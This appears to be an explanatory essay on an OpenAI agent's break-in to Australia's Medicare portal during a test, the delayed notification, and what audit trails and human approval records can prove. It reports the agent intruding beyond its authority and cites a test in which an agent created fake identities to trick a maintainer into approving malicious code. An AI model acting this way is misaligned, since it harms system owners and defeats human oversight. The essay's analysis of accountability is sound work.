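Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. The times are Australian Eastern Standard Time:

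| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal. In the United States it is still June 18 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review covering "billions" of stored runs |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tip-offs from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
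| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare portal incident public on September 24. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) counts from June 18 to September 10, which mixes an American date with an Australian one. In a single time zone, the gap was 83 days. To avoid this kind of error, an audit trail that crosses borders needs a time zone on every entry.

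### Records that nobody read

OpenAI had records of the run from June, and they were good enough for the company to describe the agent's commands three months later, but no one read them for up to 54 days. OpenAI then knew of the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and the news took another nine days to reach the top of the government. More detailed logging wouldn't by itself have shortened any of these delays.

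OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the second delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI now intends to notify victims even when its information is incomplete.

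Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Services Australia had evidently not noticed it in twelve weeks, so either its systems hadn't recorded the intrusion clearly or nobody had looked. OpenAI, whose agent had caused the breach, therefore held the evidence, and Services Australia depended on the company to search its files and report what it found.

Searching old records is also expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on about 7,000 dedicated processors to help review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to tests from November 2025.

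Reading the records during a run gives much faster results. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff contained the incident within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its training models in real time during tests. He said this made it possible to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The incidents differ in seriousness and setting, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap between hours and weeks.

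### What remains disputed

Albanese said in September that the agent had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account didn't mention this, and Novaknown described it as an uncorroborated allegation under forensic investigation. But OpenAI's email, which ABC News later obtained, had already told Services Australia about the test file. If the public had seen that email, one of the main factual disputes in the first days could have been much narrower.

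Accounts still conflict on whether the agent accessed credentials. Dinheiro Vivo reports that it consulted some, but OpenAI said in its email that its review found no evidence of access to credentials, personal information or patient records. The government also had no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, though Albanese limited that statement to what officials believed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

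It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, but the lack of a report is weak evidence that no offence took place.

A government review might have settled some of this. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were adequate. The department worked with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose own handling of the email was part of the incident. On November 10 the government published the review's 18 recommendations but withheld its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Most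 of what the public knows about the agent's commands therefore still comes from OpenAI.

### A duty to report, and a duty to look

The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the committee that notifying victims was at their discretion. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties. The recommendations go less far than that plan, since the third is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

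Much will depend on when the reporting period starts. If Australia had a limit of 15 days from awareness, like the EU's general limit for serious incidents, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before it did. But the rule wouldn't have affected the 54 days before that. The reporting period would also never start for a company that never searched its records, so a deadline works only alongside a duty to monitor.

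The government is also considering an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Prosecutors would then have less need to find an employee who intended the break-in, and the case would probably depend on the company's precautions. The important records would be those of its test plans, access restrictions and responses to alerts.

### What an approval entry proves

Responsibility in neither case depended on a person having approved the harmful step, yet many companies rely on human approval as their main safeguard. Infosecurity Magazine calls for every agent to have a named owner and an approval record, and for every authorisation record to show any human approval the action required.

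An approval entry is good evidence that someone consented to a stated action, but much weaker evidence that they were able to judge it. Okafor's approval came 7 minutes and 18 seconds after the refund cap escalated the call, but she may have spent seven of those minutes on another customer. To find out, an investigator needs to know when she opened the request and how many others were in her queue.

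She also needed the right information. If the review tool had shown the draft email without the order price, she might have taken $1,875 for the price of a sofa. An agent may even try to deceive the reviewer. In the AI Security Institute's test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade the human maintainer to approve it. An approval obtained that way would be genuine and correctly logged, but it would be almost no evidence that the code was safe.

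A reviewer who can approve refunds may still have limited authority. They may have to justify every refusal to a manager, or be able to reject one refund but not stop an agent that keeps making the same mistake. The shop's rules and staffing records would show these limits better than the audit trail.

A shop's approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of its reviews. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 refunds, of which 30 are wrong. One rejects all 30 and nothing else, for an approval rate of 97%. The other rejects only 15 of them, for a rate of 98.5%. The rates differ by only 1.5 points, although the second reviewer let half the mistakes through. A rate near 100% could mean that the agent makes very few mistakes or that reviewers are approving refunds without reading them.

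A better test is to plant known errors in the queue, with the payment system set to block them, and count how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 has a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The shop should plant errors at both busy and quiet times, and include plausible ones such as a $187 refund on a $178 order, which is much harder to spot than a $1,875 refund on a $42 order.

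### Who should answer for an approved mistake

Supporters of named approvers argue that a person whose name is on a decision has a reason to read it carefully, and that an investigator then has someone to question. When a whole team is responsible, a warning can sit in a shared inbox, as OpenAI's email did for a day and a half.

The objection to naming a responsible person is that they may take the blame for a system they can't control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. A company could put one employee in charge of 400 approvals an hour, keep an accurate record of each click, and blame the employee when a bad refund goes out. The record wouldn't show the company's decision to assign a workload that made careful review impossible.

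The objection is right about a reviewer in that position, but not about every reviewer. If Okafor had seen the $42 price beside the $1,875 refund, had time to compare them and could have refused, it would be fair to hold her accountable for approving it, but not for the agent's tendency to copy order numbers, which she couldn't correct. The shop should therefore also record who put the agent into service, who set the $100 cap and who decided how many requests each reviewer handles.

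A customer doesn't have to wait for the company to work out which employee was responsible. Rivers never asked who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot, and Moffatt's entitlement to the money didn't depend on the answer.
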